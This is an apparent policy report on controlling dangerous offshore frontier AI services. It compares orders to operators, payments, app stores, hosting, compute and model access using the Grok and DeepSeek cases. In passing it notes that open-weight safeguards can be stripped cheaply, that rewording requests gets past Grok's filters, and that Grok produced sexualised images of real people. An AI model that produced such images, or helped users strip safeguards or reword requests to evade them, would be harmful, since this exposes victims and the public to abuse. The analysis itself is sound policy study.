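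Chip controls can still delay the training of new frontier models outside the countries and companies that have the chips, and they can keep an offshore service small. How much each of these helps depends on the danger. If a model can help a few people build a biological weapon, keeping the service small gives little protection, because one server is enough to provide that help. The harm from large-scale automated fraud or hacking grows with the number of tokens the service can produce, so an operator limited to a few servers can do much less of it.

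Delay also helps more against some threats than others. A model that can find flaws in software is most dangerous while defenders have nothing better. If defenders get a stronger model a year earlier, they can repair many of the flaws it finds before criminals can run something similar. A year's delay is less useful against a biological weapon unless governments spend it on vaccines, detection equipment and controls on the laboratory supplies an attacker would need.

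## Which controls would work against a dangerous frontier model service

A service abroad might offer a frontier model that will help any customer break into computer networks, run frauds or design a biological weapon. Governments could try the controls they have used against nudify sites and scam callers, and could also restrict the service's supply of chips. How likely these controls are to work depends mainly on who runs the service and where its model comes from.

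### Three kinds of service

A dangerous frontier model service could take at least three forms:

- A tolerated service is a large business that its home state allows to operate. It trains its own model, has a well-known brand and serves millions of people, most of whom use it for ordinary work.
- A hidden service runs a copy of an open-weight or stolen model. Its owners conceal who they are, and one server with eight accelerators is enough for a few hundred customers.
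- A reseller has no copy of the model. It sells access to another company's service, using accounts that it opened under false names or stole from honest customers, as Storm-2139 did.

A tolerated service that publishes its model's parameters can also give rise to hidden ones, which may outlive it.

### Casual and determined users

An invented example shows why success against nudify services may not carry over. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 99,000 are casual users who give up easily and 1,000 are determined users who will look for another way. A government's controls remove 90 percent of the casual users and 10 percent of the determined ones.

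| | Casual users | Determined users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| After the controls | 9,900 | 900 | 10,800 |
| Reduction | 90% | 10% | 89% |

If every user does the same amount of harm, harm falls by 89 percent. If only determined users can cause a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes falls by 10 percent, and the chance of at least one can fall by less. For example, if each of *n* determined users has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It falls from 63 percent with 1,000 users to 59 percent with 900.

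Nudification is closer to the equal-harm version, since a schoolboy who gives up spares a classmate. Biological weapons are closer to the other version, because one success could kill a great many people. Fraud and hacking are in between, because a few skilled groups do much of the damage but each additional criminal adds to it.

The 90 percent figure is fairly realistic. Booters that reopened after police seized their domains drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. Nobody seems to have measured the other figure, and 10 percent may be too pessimistic, because determined people are not always skilled or careful. iSpoof's customers were determined enough to rob strangers, yet many paid a service that kept records of them. But the fraud group in Kent carried on for 13 months after iSpoof closed. A control that stopped half of the determined users would do more to prevent a catastrophe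 than one that stopped every casual user.

Supporters of these controls can reply that even a determined user loses time, leaves evidence and has to work on a smaller scale. The best evidence about time comes from a joint investigation by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), which relays an American AI developer's September 2026 report on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company. According to the developer, the model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public therefore gave defenders roughly five months to repair software flaws before anyone able to run Zhipu's model had the same ability.

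A control can make it harder or easier for police to gather evidence. Masnick and Bode report on Techdirt that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them. A company that operates openly can make such reports, but nobody reports a person who runs a model on a private computer. A control that drives determined users off a large service could therefore deprive police of a useful source. The control helps police more if those users move to a smaller service that keeps records. In the invented example, determined users grow from 1 percent of all users to 8 percent, so investigators who obtained the customer list would have far fewer harmless people to rule out.

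Reducing a service's scale, like limiting chips, helps against fraud and hacking but does almost nothing to stop a single customer from designing a weapon.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is an example of a tolerated service, at least for governments outside the United States. It is a general chatbot with many lawful uses, and xAI runs it openly from America. In late 2025, X users found that Grok would turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures and post them publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

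Governments reacted unusually quickly. The table combines dates from ISD, Ofcom (2026) and the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 5 | Ofcom asks X for an explanation |
| January 9 | xAI limits access to paying users |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
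| January 14 | xAI adds safeguards against "undressing" edits |
| January 15 | The Philippines announces a ban |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). They could move fast because they had already blocked websites over pornography and gambling, so they had the legal powers and the practice. They also presented the blocks as temporary, so they could offer to restore access if xAI made changes. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on February 1 "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", as the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia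 lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports.

The blocks can't have caused xAI's first restriction, which came a day before them. They may have contributed to the safeguards of January 14, as may Ofcom's investigation and the bad publicity. Still, the three countries have more than 400 million people between them, and xAI made promises to regain access to them. An operator that could lose customers will negotiate even with governments that can't punish it.

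Public requests to Grok fell sharply. ISD found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. More than half, at least 214,000, appeared in the roughly two weeks up to January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some users probably stopped because they would have had to pay or because Grok refused, and others because the craze had passed. ISD counted only requests on X, so it would have missed anyone who moved to Grok's separate app or to a nudify site.

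ISD concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped producing these pictures on X. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images, even after telling Grok that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a filter that refuses the usual requests may fail on others. A filter that stops most requests prevents most of the harm from a nudification tool, but it would be much less adequate for a model that can help design a weapon, because a determined user will keep rewording the request.

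Pressure on the app stores achieved less. According to the law firm Baker Botts, three US senators asked Apple and Google on January 9 to remove X and Grok from their stores. Neither company appears to have done so, although that month they removed dozens of small nudify apps after the Tech Transparency Project sent them a list. The stores' reluctance is understandable, since removing X would have taken the app away from millions of people who had never asked for a fake nude. A frontier model service with mostly honest customers would benefit from the same reluctance.

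The formal investigations have been slow. By October, Ofcom had not made even a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, but Ofcom said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. A regulator that relies on a company's own risk reports may therefore learn of a dangerous feature only after people have used it.

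Ofcom also discovered a gap in its powers. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the Act does not cover a chatbot that only responds to one user at a time, doesn't search the internet and can't produce pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The same gap would apply to a chatbot that privately gave a user instructions for making a weapon, unless Parliament has closed it since.

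### When the home state objects

A tolerated service may have a powerful government behind it. In January, while Britain was threatening to ban X over Grok, US Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers said "nothing is off the table" in response. According to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*, the options included barring British officials from travelling to the United States. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* notes that the United States has itself banned foreign apps.

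The threat does not appear to have stopped Ofcom's investigation. It may have made ministers more cautious, but Ofcom also had legal reasons to be cautious. In February, Ofcom said that blocking a site was a significant intervention and that it was unlikely to do this routinely, given the effect on free expression.

American support for X continued in a separate case. The European Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because its blue check marks could mislead users. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to annul the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A department official accused the Commission of pursuing companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The Commission replied that it would defend the fine in court.

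Yet X also offered a plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). A large company can fight a fine with its government's help and still change its product to stay in a market of about 450 million people.

A home state is not always united, either. In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that they had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). Foreign regulators could share evidence with such officials, who can enforce a judgment against an American company without worrying about retaliation. Regulators probably don't have this option against a company in China or Russia.

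### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, after DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which kept out new users who relied on the stores but left the app on phones that already had it.

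Germany tried to act against DeepSeek through the same app stores. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or meet the EU's conditions for sending data to China. DeepSeek did neither, so in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The law requires the stores to examine such a report but lets them decide what to do about it. Google said it was reviewing the notice, but neither company appears to have announced a decision.

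No public figures seem to show whether Italians or Germans used DeepSeek less afterwards. App store downloads would be a poor measure, because people could also use the website or American cloud companies that host DeepSeek's open-weight models.

This kind of displacement was acceptable to Italy and Berlin because they objected to users' data going to China, and a copy of the model on a European server doesn't send it there. But if the model helped people build weapons, a copy in Frankfurt would be just as dangerous as the original in Hangzhou, so an order that solved the privacy problem could leave that danger unchanged.

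### American companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees published their report on American businesses that use open-weight models from China. It is the best available evidence on how hard it would be to withdraw a model that honest companies depend on. The chairmen are openly hostile to Chinese AI, so their account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution, but the usage figures come from the businesses.

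Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

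A sudden ban would therefore hurt lawful users most. DoorDash would have to test a replacement and make sure orders still arrive, while a criminal could keep using the old model. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, warned that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this argument, but the chairmen accept part of it. In a July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost.

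Their recommendations are correspondingly limited. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These measures could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but they would do little against a hidden service, whose owner has no federal contracts and won't publish a list.

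Officials also cannot cut off payments from a model's users to its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. They had downloaded the models, so there was no subscription to cancel or payment for a bank to refuse.

Withdrawing the model itself is no easier. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist, since January 2025. The listing restricts what American companies may send to Zhipu, but does not stop Zhipu from publishing models or anyone else from downloading them.

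Hackers have apparently used such models already. The committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Defenders use such tools too, so a company that distributes them would be reluctant to remove them. An attacker who can run the tool and the model privately doesn't need an illegal service, so closing one would not have prevented this kind of attack.

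### Is sexual imagery the easier case?

No published study seems to directly compare enforcement against nudify services with enforcement against dangerous frontier models, but several arguments about Grok and DeepSeek are relevant to the comparison.

Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve with more contested content if they can't meaningfully enforce the law against child sexual abuse material, which is plainly illegal. Baker Botts similarly says regulators agree unusually well about sexual imagery, unlike bias or transparency in AI. On this view, nudification is an easy case, and governments should expect worse results with frontier models. Governments would find it hard even to agree on which models are dangerous, since a model that can find software flaws helps both hackers and the people who fix the flaws.

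But governments may try harder when they fear a catastrophe. Commerce got two of Anthropic's models taken offline on the day it sent its letter, while Ofcom has spent almost a year on Grok. Intelligence agencies, police and sanctions officials would probably join a search for a service that helped people make biological weapons, and no country has treated a nudify site that way. With more effort, governments should get much better results against operators they can find, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

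The Lowy Institute's warning about the bans in Southeast Asia applies both to nudify and voice-clone services and to frontier AI services. If each country acts alone, companies face a patchwork of rules, and users may move to services with fewer restrictions. An earlier House investigation of DeepSeek responded sensibly to this kind of uncertainty. It recommended strengthening export controls while also preparing for them to fail, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*.

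### The controls one by one

The three tests for a chokepoint (dependence, concentration and replacement) apply to each control.

Orders to the operator are the strongest control over a tolerated service, because the service can't run without its owner and no other company can quickly take over. The home state can enforce such an order. Other governments have to bargain with access to customers in their countries, as Indonesia did over Grok and as Australia did on a smaller scale when nudify services added age checks. An order against a hidden service is useless until police find the operator, and even then somebody else with the same weights can open another service. An order to a reseller has the same weakness, but officials can also ask the company that owns the model to act.

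Card payments are important to a tolerated service that sells subscriptions, and there are few card networks. But large business customers can pay by bank transfer, and banks would hesitate to drop a client with millions of honest users. Investors or a government could also cover the losses. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that state money already helps leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. A hidden service needs cards much less. Its server costs about $210,000 a year to rent, which about 40 customers could cover at the price Russian Coms charged for its web version, and a group that small can manage to pay in cryptocurrency. A reseller offering cheap access to thousands of people is more likely to need cards, but one like Storm-2139 pays nothing for the model and can survive on a small income.

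Casual users find a tolerated service through app stores and search engines, and Apple and Google control most of that access on phones. If they removed it, the service would still have its website and the customers who already know it. A hidden service can find customers on forums and Telegram, and may prefer to stay out of search results. Resellers can disguise their products as ordinary chat apps. App store checks would catch some of them, until they return under new names.

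Redirecting domain names and blocking services nationally have a similar effect. An American court could order a foreign company's .com address redirected, and internet providers can keep most casual users in one country from reaching a tolerated service. Business customers would recover quickly, because their programmers need only change the address their software sends requests to. A hidden service can avoid using a domain name by giving each customer a numerical address. A reseller needs an address that customers can find, but can replace it within hours.

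Hosting companies have little power over a tolerated service that owns its data centres or rents them in its home country. They have more power over a hidden service that runs a large model, because its operator must rent suitable accelerators and can't use just any cheap web host. But many companies rent these out, and an operator with a backup could probably move within days. A reseller needs only an ordinary web server, because it forwards requests to somebody else's data centre.

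Restricting access to computing power is most useful against a tolerated service, which needs thousands of accelerators from a handful of designers and can't replace them quickly. A cut-off would limit how many people the company can serve and delay its next model, though the accelerators it already owns would keep working. Restrictions are less useful against a hidden service with one server, which can buy smuggled accelerators or rent some through a front company, and against a reseller, which uses the model owner's accelerators.

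A reseller depends completely on access to the model. As Microsoft showed with Storm-2139, a supplier can cut off that access wherever the operators live if it can recognise their accounts, but recognising them may be difficult. Mahmood testified to Congress that all the major American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of misusing their models. The Chinese developers allegedly opened fraudulent accounts, sent huge numbers of questions and trained their own models on the answers. If accounts used on that scale could escape notice for long enough to be useful, a small reseller's stolen accounts could too. Model owners could make evasion harder by verifying customers before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities and by linking accounts that share payment details or patterns of use.

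No government appears to have tried to close a dangerous frontier model service abroad, so the ratings in the table are inferences from the cases of nudify services, scam callers, Grok and DeepSeek.

| Control | Tolerated service | Hidden service | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to the operator | Strong from the home state, moderate from a large foreign market | Weak unless police can find and arrest the operator | Weak, for the same reason |
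| Card payments | Moderate: sales fall, but others may cover the losses | Weak: a few customers can pay in cryptocurrency | Moderate if it has many small customers, otherwise weak |
| App stores and search | Moderate: fewer new casual users | Weak: it finds customers elsewhere | Moderate against disguised apps, otherwise weak |
| Domain names and blocking | Moderate: keeps out casual users, usually in one country | Weak: it can do without a domain name | Weak: a new address takes hours |
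| Hosting | Weak from abroad | Moderate for a few days, then weak | Weak: any web server will do |
| Computing power | Moderate: limits growth and delays the next model | Weak: it needs only one server | None directly: it uses the model owner's chips |
| Access to the model | None: it owns the model | None: it has a copy | Strong if the owner can recognise its accounts |
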